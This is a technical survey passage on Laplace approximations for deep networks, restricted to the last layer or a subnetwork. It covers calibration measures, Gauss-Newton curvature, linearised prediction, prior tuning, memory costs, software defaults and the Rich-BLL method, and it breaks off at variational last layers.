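# Laplace approximations restricted to the last layer or a subnetwork of a deep network: cost and calibration

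## The Laplace approximation and its cost in deep networks

The Laplace approximation turns a trained neural network into a Bayesian one by placing a Gaussian distribution around the weights found in training. The network then has a range of plausible weights instead of a single setting, and every prediction comes with a variance. Pierre-Simon Laplace published the idea in 1774. In a modern network, the Gaussian's covariance matrix has far too many entries to store, so practitioners often restrict the Gaussian to the last layer or a chosen subset of the weights and treat all the other weights as if training had found them exactly. This restriction saves memory and computation, but its effect on the quality of the uncertainty estimates is harder to determine and depends partly on how good the unrestricted Gaussian was.

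### Overconfidence and its measures

A classification network computes one number per class, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The largest probability serves as the network's confidence, but it is often a poor guide to how likely the answer is to be right. In *Bayesian Deep Learning via Subnetwork Inference*, Daxberger, Nalisnick and colleagues (2021) describe deep networks as poorly calibrated and overconfident, especially when the test data differ from the training data. In *Laplace Redux*, Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and then showed it images of house numbers, scenes and other kinds of objects from three other collections. The network's average confidence on these images was 76%, whereas a network with no basis for an answer should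 give each class about 10%. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) write in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that nobody questions a wrong answer given with 95% confidence, while a report of high uncertainty lets a person step in before the decision.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the observed frequency of being right: of all the predictions made at 80% confidence, 80% should turn out correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the test predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin $b$ by its share $n_b/n$ of the predictions:

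$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

A poor classifier can have a low ECE. For example, a network that gives every class a probability of 10% has an ECE of zero on a test set with ten equally common classes. Papers therefore usually also report the negative log-likelihood (NLL), the average of $-\log p$ over the test set, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the true class. An example contributes 0.11 to this average if $p$ is 0.9 and 4.6 if $p$ is 0.01, before dividing by the number of examples, so a few confident mistakes can dominate it.

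Neither measure applies to out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are of a kind absent from the training data, because they may have no correct class. Researchers instead test how well an uncertainty score, commonly the entropy of the predicted probabilities, separates OOD inputs from ordinary test inputs. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It depends only on how the scores rank the inputs, so a method can lower a network's confidence on every input without changing the AUROC.

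A Bayesian treatment adds epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited data and would shrink with more. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data themselves, such as a blurred digit that could be a 1 or a 7, and more examples will not remove it. Gillis and Trappenberg stress that the line between the two is a modelling convention that moves with the choice of model and input features. A network with a single setting of its weights can express aleatoric uncertainty through its softmax probabilities, but it cannot express epistemic uncertainty, because it leaves out the many other settings that might have fitted the training data about as well and disagreed about a new input.

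### From trained weights to a Gaussian

Let $\theta$ be the vector of all $D$ weights, and $f(x,\theta)$ the vector of $C$ outputs (the logits, in classification) for an input $x$. Ordinary training with weight decay minimises a loss of the form

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p\bigl(y_n \mid f(x_n,\theta)\bigr) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

over the $N$ training examples. The first term is the familiar cross-entropy loss, or the squared error in regression with Gaussian noise. The second penalises large weights. Up to a constant it is also the negative logarithm of a Gaussian distribution over the weights with mean zero and variance $1/\lambda$, and this allows a Bayesian reading of the whole procedure. The Gaussian is the prior, the distribution one assumes before seeing data, and $\lambda$ is the prior precision, the inverse of its variance. By Bayes' rule the posterior,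 the distribution over weights after seeing the data, is proportional to $\exp(-L(\theta))$. The weights $\theta^*$ that minimise the loss are thus the most probable weights, or the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate.

The posterior itself has no usable closed form, since $L$ is a complicated function of millions of variables. The Laplace approximation replaces $L$ by its second-order Taylor expansion around $\theta^*$:

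$$L(\theta) \approx L(\theta^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\theta^*)^\top H\,(\theta-\theta^*)$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the $D\times D$ matrix of second derivatives of the loss at $\theta^*$. The first-order term is missing because the gradient is zero at a minimum. Taking the exponential of the negative of this expression gives, up to a constant factor, $\exp\bigl(-\tfrac12(\theta-\theta^*)^\top H(\theta-\theta^*)\bigr)$, which anyone who has met the multivariate Gaussian will recognise. So the approximate posterior is

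$$p(\theta \mid \text{data}) \approx \mathcal{N}\bigl(\theta^*,\, H^{-1}\bigr)$$

The covariance is the inverse of the curvature. The variance is small in directions where the loss rises steeply away from $\theta^*$, because the data constrain the weights there, and large where the loss is flat and many settings fit equally well. Weight decay adds $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction, so a direction about which the data carry no information keeps its prior variance of $1/\lambda$.

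This procedure does not change training, so it can be applied to a network that somebody else has already trained. It rests on two assumptions that are doubtful in deep learning. The first is that the posterior is approximately a single Gaussian. In support, *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (Antorán Cabiscol, 2024) cites the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which states that under fairly weak conditions the posterior tends to a Gaussian as the number of observations grows. But the classical form of the theorem assumes a fixed number of parameters, and a deep network commonly has many more weights than training examples. The second assumption is that training ended at a minimum. Practitioners usually stop before then to avoid overfitting, so the first-order term that the approximation omits is only approximately zero.

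### The Gauss-Newton matrix

The exact Hessian is awkward for two reasons. It contains the second derivatives of the network itself, which are too expensive to compute for a large model. It may also have negative eigenvalues, and inverting it would then yield negative variances, which is to say no Gaussian at all. Both troubles come from one term. Write $J_n$ for the Jacobian of the $n$-th training input, the $C\times D$ matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, and $\Lambda_n$ for the $C\times C$ matrix of second derivatives of $-\log p(y_n\mid f)$ with respect to the outputs $f$. As Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, set it out, the chain rule splits the curvature of each example's loss into two parts:

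$$-\nabla^2_\theta \log p(y_n\mid f) = J_n^\top \Lambda_n J_n \;-\; \sum_{c=1}^{C} r_{n,c}\,\nabla^2_\theta f_c(x_n,\theta)$$

The residual $r_{n,c}$ is the derivative of $\log p(y_n\mid f)$ with respect to output $c$, and is close to zero when the network already predicts the example well. The generalised Gauss-Newton matrix (GGN) keeps the first part and drops the second, and with it the second derivatives of the network. Adding the prior gives the matrix that nearly all current work uses in place of the Hessian:

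$$H \approx \sum_{n=1}^{N} J_n^\top \Lambda_n J_n + \lambda I$$

For the usual losses $\Lambda_n$ has no negative eigenvalues, so the sum has none either, and the term $\lambda I$ makes the whole matrix invertible. For these losses the GGN also coincides with the Fisher information matrix, the expected outer product of the gradients of the log-likelihood when one draws the labels from the network's own predictions. This is why the literature uses the two names almost interchangeably. (The "empirical Fisher", which uses the actual training labels, is a different matrix.)

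What justifies dropping the second part? It would vanish if the residuals were all zero, but Immer and colleagues point out that a perfect fit to the training data is neither realistic nor desirable. It would also vanish if the outputs were linear in the weights. Their proposal is to take this second condition at its word. Using the GGN amounts to replacing the network by its first-order expansion around the trained weights,

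$$f_{\text{lin}}(x,\theta) = f(x,\theta^*) + J(x)\,(\theta-\theta^*),$$

which is still a complicated function of the input but a linear function of the weights. On this view the GGN is a change of model, made before anyone approximates a posterior.

### Prediction with the linearised network

If the posterior belongs to the linearised network, then one ought to predict with the linearised network too, and this turns out to be both easier and better. A linear function of a Gaussian variable is again Gaussian, and so the outputs for a new input $x$ have the distribution

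$$f(x) \sim \mathcal{N}\bigl(f(x,\theta^*),\; J(x)\,H^{-1}J(x)^\top\bigr)$$

The mean is the trained network's output. The predictive variance is the covariance $J H^{-1} J^\top$, a small $C\times C$ matrix. It is large when the outputs for $x$ depend on combinations of weights that the training data constrain only weakly. In regression, one adds the variance of the observation noise. If that noise is Gaussian, the posterior of the linearised network is exactly Gaussian, so the linearisation is the only remaining approximation. Papers on restricted versions generally use "full posterior" to mean this linearised Gaussian over all the weights, not the exact Bayesian posterior, which nobody can compute for a large network.

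The more obvious way to predict is to draw sets of weights from the Gaussian, run the original network with each, and average the results, but this fails badly. Immer and colleagues show why with a classifier that has only two parameters, a slope $w$ and a shift $b$ in the function $5\tanh(wx+b)$, on data where the class changes from 0 to 1 as $x$ increases. Long runs of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but nearly exact sampling method, give a posterior that is skewed and confined to positive slopes. The Gaussian is symmetric and also covers some negative slopes. Samples with negative slopes give classifiers with the two classes reversed, and averaging these with sensible classifiers pulls the predicted probabilities towards 0.5. The linearised function extends the behaviour near $\theta^*$ in a straight line, so the same samples do little harm.

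Sampling weights from the Gaussian does more damage in large networks. On CIFAR-10, Immer and colleagues' convolutional network reached 80.9% accuracy with its trained weights, 21.7% when they averaged over sampled weights, and 81.4% when they used the same Gaussian with the linearised network. Tuning the prior does not fix sampling, since linearised prediction did better at every prior precision they tried in small-scale tests. Their calibration results are more mixed. On CIFAR-10, the linearised prediction had a higher ECE than the plain trained network, 0.084 against 0.066. An equivalent formulation that uses covariances between data points, and so implicitly keeps the full weight covariance, lowered the ECE to 0.017 despite using only 3,200 of the training images. Immer and colleagues attribute the gain to the full covariance, which the first version had approximated. This is plausible,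 though the two versions also differ in how much training data they use.

### From variance to confidence

Classification needs one more step, because the Gaussian describes the logits and the user wants probabilities. With two classes there is a single logit, with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, and the probability is the average of the logistic function $\sigma$ over that Gaussian. This integral has no closed form. It does have one if a rescaled Gaussian cumulative distribution function, the probit, stands in for the logistic function, and the result is the probit approximation:

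$$p \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}\right)$$

A logit of 4 gives a confidence of 0.982 when its variance is zero. The confidence falls to 0.967 at a variance of 1, 0.858 at 10 and 0.653 at 100. It approaches one half as the variance grows without limit, but the predicted class never changes. Temperature scaling, the standard remedy for overconfidence that takes little compute, also divides the logits by a number, but it uses the same number for every input. With the Laplace approximation, the divisor depends on the input, so confidence can fall on an unfamiliar image and stay high on a familiar one, provided the variance is larger for the unfamiliar image.

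With several classes, the same recipe divides each logit by its own factor $\sqrt{1+\pi\Sigma_{cc}/8}$, where $\Sigma_{cc}$ is the variance of logit $c$, and then applies the softmax, ignoring correlations between logits. The resulting class boundaries are exactly those of the trained network for two classes, but with more than two this is guaranteed only when the logits have equal variances. Daxberger and colleagues' subnetwork paper describes the boundaries as exactly the same without making this distinction. For example, a logit of 4 with variance 10 shrinks to 1.8, below a logit of 3.9 with no variance. In practice such changes should be rare, because they require nearly equal top logits with very different variances.

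### The prior precision

The example shows that the size of the variance matters a great deal, and that size depends largely on the prior precision $\lambda$. If the data carried no information, the predictive variance would be $J(x)J(x)^\top/\lambda$, so halving $\lambda$ would double it. Antorán Cabiscol warns that the natural first choice, the $\lambda$ that corresponds to the weight decay used in training, often gives miscalibrated uncertainty. Most authors choose $\lambda$ again after training, keeping the weights fixed.

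One of the two main ways to choose $\lambda$ is to try several values and keep the one with the best log-likelihood on validation data. This is simple, and Immer and colleagues did it separately for each dataset, architecture and method. But validation data resemble the training data, so a $\lambda$ that suits them can leave the network overconfident on outliers, as Daxberger and colleagues report in *Laplace Redux*, citing earlier work by Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig. To address this, Kristiadi and colleagues added a term that rewards high entropy on a set of out-of-distribution inputs, which requires having such a set.

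The other way uses no held-out data. The marginal likelihood is the probability of the training data averaged over all weights that the prior allows, and the Gaussian approximation supplies an estimate of it:

$$\log p(\text{data}\mid\lambda) \approx \log p(\text{data}\mid\theta^*) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta^*\rVert^2 - \frac12\sum_{i=1}^{D}\log\!\left(1+\frac{g_i}{\lambda}\right)$$

The $g_i$ are the eigenvalues of the GGN without its prior term. When the weights stay fixed, the first term does not depend on $\lambda$. The second favours a small $\lambda$, since large weights are improbable under a narrow prior. The third favours a large $\lambda$, because it penalises a wide prior that the data then rule out almost entirely. The maximum lies where these two terms balance. One can also update $\lambda$ this way during training, but Daxberger and colleagues found that this works reliably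 only with a posterior over all the weights. Whatever the method, the results are very sensitive to the choice of $\lambda$.

### The cost, and approximations that keep every weight

The matrix $H$ has $D^2$ entries, and inverting it takes on the order of $D^3$ operations. ResNet-18, a standard image classifier that is small by current measures, has about 11.2 million weights in its ten-class version. At four bytes per number, the weights take up 45 megabytes, while the $1.25\times10^{14}$ entries of $H$ would take up about 500 terabytes. Inverting $H$ would take some $10^{21}$ operations.

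The Jacobians also take substantial memory and computation. The matrix $J(x)$ has $C\times D$ entries for each input and requires $C$ backward passes through the network. For ResNet-18 with ten classes, it takes about 450 megabytes per image. For a network with 25 million weights and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, it takes 100 gigabytes. The linearised model is equivalent to a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions specified by the covariances between inputs, so one can invert a matrix over data instead of one over weights. But that matrix has a row for every training example and output, so it is no smaller for large datasets. Methods now exist that sample from the full posterior without forming either matrix, but they require considerable computation.

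The approximation that needs the least memory keeps only the diagonal of $H$, which has $D$ entries. It treats the weights as independent, and David MacKay, who brought the Laplace approximation to neural networks, advised against it. The small-scale results of Immer and colleagues support his advice. On each of eight tabular classification tasks, with networks of two hidden layers of 50 units, the diagonal version had a worse NLL than the full one, for instance 0.618 against 0.428 on a dataset of vehicle silhouettes. However, the plain trained network had a lower NLL than full linearised Laplace on five of the eight tasks, with a wide gap on handwritten digits (0.094 against 0.250).

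The Kronecker-factored approximation (KFAC) is the usual compromise. It drops correlations between layers, and within each layer it writes the curvature matrix as a Kronecker product of two small ones:

$$H_{\text{layer}} \approx A \otimes G + \lambda I$$

In this product, every entry of $A$ multiplies a whole copy of $G$. Up to a factor for the number of examples, $A$ is the average outer product of the layer's inputs, and $G$ is the same average for the gradients at the layer's outputs. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights, and its exact curvature matrix would take 275 gigabytes to store, while the two factors take about 2 megabytes. Inversion is also fast, because the eigenvalues of $A\otimes G$ are the products of the eigenvalues of $A$ and $G$, and $\lambda$ is simply added to each product. The approximation assumes that a layer's inputs and the gradients at its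 outputs are independent across the data, which is not justified in general.

Some implementations instead add $\sqrt{\lambda}$ to the diagonal of each factor, a shortcut known as dampening. Expanding $(A+\sqrt\lambda I)\otimes(G+\sqrt\lambda I)$ gives $A\otimes G$ and $\lambda I$ plus two cross terms, $\sqrt\lambda\,(A\otimes I)$ and $\sqrt\lambda\,(I\otimes G)$, which come from neither the data nor the prior and shrink the posterior covariance. Immer and colleagues suspect that this unintended shrinkage explains why some earlier work could sample weights without the collapse in accuracy described above. With dampening, sampling on CIFAR-10 gave 80.8% accuracy.

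*Laplace Redux* compares the three structures directly on a small convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing. Daxberger and colleagues tuned the prior precision during training by marginal likelihood and averaged the results over three runs.

| Structure of the covariance | Test NLL | Accuracy | AUROC for OOD inputs | Prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
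| Diagonal | 0.302 | 89.4% | 0.832 | 29.5 s |
| KFAC | 0.282 | 89.9% | 0.836 | 30.6 s |
| Full | 0.285 | 89.8% | 0.876 | 62.8 s |

On ordinary test data, KFAC performs as well as the full covariance and takes half the time to predict. On unfamiliar inputs, the full covariance is clearly better than both approximations, which perform about the same. These results come from one small network, and the three rows probably do not share the same weights because the tuning took place during training. Even so, the correlations that KFAC discards seem to matter most on unfamiliar inputs, which prompted the concern about overconfidence.

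### How the method came back

MacKay applied the Laplace approximation to neural networks in 1992, and his version already had most of the parts of the modern method: the Gaussian around the trained weights, the linearised prediction, the Gauss-Newton matrix and the marginal likelihood for setting the prior. His networks were small enough to use the full matrix. The method fell out of use as networks grew. Around 2000, Neil Lawrence found that its predictions were very poor without the linearisation. The revival began with KFAC, which James Martens and Roger Grosse had introduced in 2015 to speed up training. In 2018, Hippolyt Ritter, Aleksandar Botev and David Barber used KFAC to build a Laplace approximation for modern networks, sampling the weights and relying on dampening. In 2019, Khan and colleagues and Foong and colleagues brought back linearised prediction for regression. Immer and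 colleagues extended it to classification and explained why it was needed.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig studied the last-layer posterior in 2020. In 2021, Daxberger and colleagues argued that capturing "rich dependencies across the weights" within a small subnetwork may be better than a crude approximation over all of them. Diagonal and KFAC methods drop correlations in order to cover every weight, whereas a restricted posterior covers fewer weights and can keep the correlations among them. *Laplace Redux* then put all the variants into one software library. The library's default is a last-layer posterior with KFAC, applied after training, and many practitioners now meet the method in this form.

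## Last-layer posteriors

The last layer of nearly every classifier or regression network is linear. It multiplies a vector of activations by a matrix and adds a bias. A last-layer posterior keeps the earlier layers at their trained values and places the Gaussian on the final matrix alone. The earlier layers then form a fixed function $\phi(x)$ that turns each input into $r$ numbers called its features. The model becomes Bayesian linear regression on these features, or Bayesian logistic regression in classification. Gillis and Trappenberg consider last-layer variants the most practical form of the Laplace approximation.

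### From features to a variance

Regression with a single output is the simplest case. Let $w^*$ be the trained last-layer weights and $\tau^2$ the variance of the observation noise, and let $\phi(x)$ include a constant 1 to account for the bias. Then

$$\Sigma = \Bigl(\frac{1}{\tau^2}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\phi(x_n)\phi(x_n)^\top + \lambda I\Bigr)^{-1}, \qquad f(x) \sim \mathcal{N}\bigl(w^{*\top}\phi(x),\; \phi(x)^\top\Sigma\,\phi(x)\bigr).$$

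The predictive variance $\phi^\top\Sigma\phi$ is the general formula $JH^{-1}J^\top$ with the feature vector as the Jacobian, since the derivative of $w^\top\phi$ with respect to $w$ is $\phi$. The variance is small if the training features often pointed in the direction of $\phi(x)$ and large if they seldom did.

A network's outputs are linear in its last-layer weights, which makes two approximations in the general method exact. The outputs' second derivatives with respect to these weights are zero, so the Gauss-Newton matrix equals the Hessian, and the linearised prediction equals the network's own, as Daxberger and colleagues point out. The mismatch that ruined accuracy when Immer and colleagues sampled all the weights therefore cannot arise. The Gaussian shape is also less doubtful than it is for a whole network, because with the features fixed the regularised loss is convex in the last-layer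 weights and has one minimum, though early stopping may leave the trained weights some way from it.

In two-class classification the sum acquires weights. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, who also proved that such a posterior can limit the network's confidence far from the training data, put the variance $\phi^\top\Sigma\phi$ into the probit formula. For the Laplace approximation,

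$$\Sigma = \Bigl(\sum_{n=1}^{N} p_n(1-p_n)\,\phi(x_n)\phi(x_n)^\top + \lambda I\Bigr)^{-1},$$

where $p_n$ is the predicted probability for training example $n$. An example that the network fits with $p_n = 0.5$ has weight 0.25, and one that it fits with $p_n = 0.999$ has weight 0.001. A thousand examples of the second sort constrain the weights about as much as four of the first. If a network has fitted its training set almost perfectly, then, the data term is weak and the prior precision $\lambda$ largely decides the variance.

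With $C$ classes the last layer has $rC$ weights, and its curvature is a sum of Kronecker products,

$$H = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \phi(x_n)\phi(x_n)^\top \otimes \Lambda_n + \lambda I, \qquad \Lambda_n = \mathrm{diag}(p_n) - p_n p_n^\top,$$

with $p_n$ now the vector of class probabilities. In regression with equal noise on every output, $\Lambda_n$ is the same for every example, the sum collapses to a single product, and an $r\times r$ matrix is enough however many outputs there are. Softmax classification has no such shortcut, because $\Lambda_n$ changes from one example to the next. KFAC replaces the sum of products with one product of sums, so even on a single layer it is an approximation here.

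One first runs the training inputs through the trained network once and records the features and predicted probabilities. The curvature can be computed from these without labels or a backward pass through the earlier layers. One then accumulates $H$ or its factors, chooses $\lambda$ on validation data or by marginal likelihood, and inverts the result. For a new input, one ordinary forward pass gives the logits and $\phi(x)$. One computes the variance from $\phi(x)$ and uses the probit formula to convert the logits and variances into probabilities.

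### ImageNet: when the last layer is still too large

ResNet-50, a common image classifier, has about 25 million weights, and ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) used this pairing to show that its method for the full posterior scales. The last layer of ResNet-50 maps 2,048 features to 1,000 logits, so it has 2,048,000 weights, leaving out the biases, or about 8% of the total. At four bytes per number, the possible covariance structures need the following storage:

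| Structure | Numbers stored | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Full matrix, all 25 million weights | $6.3\times10^{14}$ | 2,500 TB |
| Full matrix, last layer | $4.2\times10^{12}$ | 17 TB |
| One dense block per class, last layer | $4.2\times10^{9}$ | 17 GB |
| KFAC, last layer | $5.2\times10^{6}$ | 21 MB |
| Diagonal, last layer | $2.0\times10^{6}$ | 8 MB |

For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, restricting the posterior to the last layer cuts the memory for the full covariance about 150-fold, but the matrix is still too large for an ordinary machine to store or invert. KFAC makes the problem tractable by using two factors with $2048^2$ and $1000^2$ entries, which together take up a fifth of the space of the network's weights. The full covariance is so large because ImageNet has 1000 classes. On CIFAR-10, which has 10, the last layer of a ResNet-18 has 512 by 10 weights, and their full covariance takes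 about 105 MB.

Restricting the approximation to the last layer avoids the need to store large Jacobians. The Jacobian of one image takes 100 GB for the whole network, but for the last layer it is just the feature vector repeated once per class, which can be stored once in 8 KB. Fitting also adds little computation. A forward pass of ResNet-50 takes roughly 4 billion multiplications, and adding one image to the two KFAC factors takes about 5 million.

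Prediction needs more care. Let $A$, the feature factor, have eigenvalues $a_i$ and eigenvectors $u_i$, and let $G$, the class factor, have eigenvalues $b_j$ and eigenvectors $v_j$. The variance of logit $c$ is then

$$s_c^2(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{C} v_{jc}^2 \sum_{i=1}^{r} \frac{\bigl(u_i^\top\phi(x)\bigr)^2}{a_i b_j + \lambda}.$$

Computing all 1,000 variances takes about 7 million multiplications per image, which is negligible compared with the forward pass. The full covariance between logits has a million entries, or 4 MB per image, and forming it takes around a billion multiplications. The probit formula needs only the variances, so it can skip the full covariance. The documentation of laplace, the PyTorch library from *Laplace Redux*, describes an option that keeps only the diagonal of the output covariance and makes last-layer prediction much faster when there are many outputs.

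In practice, people do use cruder structures. *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026), which compares ways of adding uncertainty to pretrained models, used last-layer KFAC on CIFAR-10 but a diagonal matrix on ImageNet, "due to constrained resources". The obstacle was more likely the covariances between logits; it can hardly have been memory for the KFAC factors. Daxberger and colleagues advise against the diagonal approximation. A benchmark's "last-layer Laplace" results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet may therefore come from different approximations.

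### Software and its defaults

The function that builds a posterior in the laplace library has two main arguments, the weights and the curvature. The weights can be the last layer (the default), a subnetwork or the whole network. The curvature can be a Kronecker (the default), diagonal, full or low-rank matrix, or the equivalent Gaussian process. Along with these defaults, Daxberger and colleagues recommend tuning the prior precision after training by marginal likelihood, and predicting with the closed-form Gaussian in regression and the probit formula in classification.

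Tuning is a separate call in laplace, and its documentation gives 1.0 as the starting value for both the prior precision $\lambda$ and the observation noise. A user who skips the tuning therefore gets $\lambda = 1$, which may be unrelated to the weight decay used in training. Training code usually averages the loss over examples, while the posterior uses the sum, so the equivalent $\lambda$ is the weight decay multiplied by the number of examples. A weight decay of 0.0001 on 1.2 million images corresponds to $\lambda = 120$.

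The laplace library finds the last layer by running one batch through the model. That layer must be PyTorch's standard linear module and must be the same in every forward pass. According to its documentation, the library has been tested on all of torchvision's classification models except SqueezeNet, which has no linear last layer.

TorchUncertainty, a broader toolkit, wraps the same library and keeps both defaults. According to its *LaplaceApprox* page, it computes the curvature on a calibration set. Because $H$ is a sum over examples, fitting on 10,000 held-out images instead of 1.2 million training images shrinks the data term about 120-fold and widens the posterior, unless one rescales the sum or a larger $\lambda$ compensates.

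Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) describe *laplax*, a newer library for JAX, as modular and aimed at research. It has no special last-layer mode. Its functions work on whatever parameters the user passes in, so users get a last-layer posterior by passing only the last layer's weights and keeping the others inside the model function. The curvature can be full, diagonal or low-rank. The 2025 release lacked a general KFAC, though users could plug in one from another package. Without one, users with a last layer as large as ImageNet's had to choose between diagonal and low-rank curvature. Tuning can use either the marginal likelihood or a held-out measure such as NLL, and because every step is differentiable, users can tune $\lambda$ and the noise together by gradient descent.

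### The part of the kernel that goes missing

The equivalent Gaussian process makes it plain what one gives up by fixing the earlier layers. Take a single output, and write $\psi(x)$ for the gradient of the output with respect to all the weights before the last layer. Before any data arrive, the covariance that the linearised network assigns to the outputs at two inputs is $k(x,x')/\lambda$, with

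$$k(x,x') = \phi(x)^\top\phi(x') + \psi(x)^\top\psi(x').$$

The kernel $k$ is the sum of a term from the last layer and a term from all the earlier layers. A last-layer posterior keeps only the first term, so it treats inputs with similar features as similar, even if they differ greatly in their effect on the earlier weights.

The training data then reduce the variance. For Gaussian noise, inverting $H$ block by block gives the full linearised variance as the last-layer variance plus a remainder:

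$$s^2_{\text{full}}(x) = \phi(x)^\top\Sigma\,\phi(x) + \rho(x)^\top Q^{-1}\rho(x), \qquad \rho(x) = \psi(x) - M_\lambda\,\phi(x).$$

Here $M_\lambda$ is the coefficient matrix from a ridge regression of $\psi$ on $\phi$ over the training inputs, with penalty $\lambda\tau^2$, and $Q$ is the curvature of the earlier weights after allowing for the last layer. Because $Q$ is positive definite, the remainder cannot be negative, so the last-layer variance never exceeds the full variance at equal $\lambda$ and $\tau^2$. The gap depends on how badly the last-layer features predict the gradients for the earlier weights at $x$.

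A network with two weights illustrates how much variance the last-layer approximation can omit. Let $f(x) = w\max(0, ux)$ with trained values $u = 1$ and $w = 3$, and consider positive inputs. The feature is $\phi(x) = x$ and the earlier gradient is $\psi(x) = 3x$. With $\lambda = \tau^2 = 1$ and one training example at $x = 1$, the last-layer variance is $0.5x^2$ and the full variance is $0.91x^2$. With a hundred examples at $x = 1$, the two differ by less than 1%. The gap closes because $\psi$ is an exact multiple of $\phi$, so data that constrain one also constrain the other. In a real network, $\psi$ has millions of entries and $\phi$ a few thousand at most. An input may then have familiar features but an unfamiliar gradient, so more data of the same kind may not close the gap.

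### Rich-BLL: folding the earlier layers into the last

Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026), in *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features*, try to recover part of the missing term without paying for the full posterior. Their paper appeared at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, and they call the method Rich-BLL, where BLL stands for Bayesian last layer. (NTK, the neural tangent kernel, is another name for the kernel $k$.)

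The method starts with a least-squares regression of the earlier layers' gradients on the last-layer features, over the $N$ training inputs:

$$\min_M \sum_{n=1}^{N}\lVert\psi(x_n) - M\phi(x_n)\rVert^2.$$

If $\psi(x) \approx M\phi(x)$, then the full kernel is approximately

$$k(x,x') \approx \phi(x)^\top\bigl(I + M^\top M\bigr)\phi(x').$$

The matrix $M$ has one row for each earlier weight, but only the $r\times r$ matrix $I + M^\top M$ enters the kernel. Its Cholesky decomposition $I + M^\top M = LL^\top$, with $L$ lower triangular, gives transformed features $L^\top\phi(x)$. One runs ordinary last-layer regression on these, with a prior precision of 1, and obtains the variance

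$$\phi(x)^\top\Bigl(\frac{1}{\tau^2}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\phi(x_n)\phi(x_n)^\top + (I + M^\top M)^{-1}\Bigr)^{-1}\phi(x).$$

Rich-BLL differs from the plain last-layer posterior only in its prior precision, which is $(I + M^\top M)^{-1}$ instead of the identity. This makes the prior wider, especially along the feature directions to which the earlier layers' gradients respond most strongly.

The variance theorem holds because $M^\top M$ has no negative eigenvalues, so the new prior precision is at most the identity. The total precision therefore cannot increase, and without subsampling of the data, the Rich-BLL variance is at least that of the plain last layer at every input, if both use the same noise and prior scale. The theorem does not determine which of two separately tuned models has the larger variance. Most users tune $\lambda$, and a plain last layer with a small enough $\lambda$ can have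 a larger variance than Rich-BLL. The theorem also does not show that the Rich-BLL variance is below that of the full posterior.

How closely the approximation matches the full posterior depends on how well the regression fits. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues prove that the approximation is exact on the training inputs if the full kernel matrix there has rank at most $r$ and the features have rank $r$. Otherwise, they bound the error in the predictive covariance by the regression's misfit at the training and test inputs. The training part is multiplied by $1/\tau^2$, so the method is more sensitive to misfit when the noise is low. As evidence that the misfit should be small, they show that a few eigenvalues dominate the kernel matrices of their networks, but they acknowledge that the last-layer features need not span the dominant directions. The regression is also fitted only to training inputs,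 so it does not constrain the misfit on out-of-distribution inputs, where the extra variance is most needed. Two inputs with identical features also still receive identical variances, because the new variance is still a function of $\phi(x)$.

Once $L$ is available, the method takes $O(Nr^2 + r^3)$ operations and $O(r^2)$ memory, the same as a plain last layer. The full posterior over all $p$ weights, in its Gaussian-process form, takes $O(N^3 + N^2p)$ operations and $O(N^2)$ memory. Finding $L$ requires one extra pass over the data to compute gradients for the earlier layers. In a ResNet-50, each of these gradients would take up 92 MB, and those of all the ImageNet training images would take up 110 TB. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues therefore multiply each gradient by a random matrix and store only the result, a much shorter vector that approximately preserves inner products.

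They also estimate $L$ and the posterior from a random subset of $k$ training examples, 40% of the data in their regression tests. Their bound on the resulting error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{k}$ and does not grow with $N$, but it applies only above a minimum $k$. With $r$ features and an allowed failure probability of $\delta$, that minimum is at least $171\,r^2\log(4r/\delta)$, because the largest squared feature norm is at least $r$ times the smallest eigenvalue of the features' second-moment matrix. For the 51 features of their regression networks and $\delta = 0.05$, the minimum is at least 3.7 million examples, but each of their five regression datasets has fewer than 10,000. The support for subsampling is therefore empirical. In their tests it changed the results very little, and Rich-BLL improved on the plain last layer.

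The derivation covers regression with one output. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues adapted it to classification with one transformation for all classes, which did better than a separate one for each class.

### Variational last layers

A different family of methods learns the last-layer Gaussian while the network trains. Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024), in *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*, give the last layer a mean $\bar w$ and a covariance $S$ as trainable parameters and optimise them jointly with the earlier layers. In regression the quantity to maximise, apart from the usual weight decay on the earlier layers and a prior on the noise, is

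$$\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Bigl(\log\mathcal{N}\bigl(y_n\mid\bar w^\top\phi(x_n),\tau^2\bigr) - \frac{\phi(x_n)^\top S\,\phi(x_n)}{2\tau^2}\Bigr) - \frac1N\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p).$$

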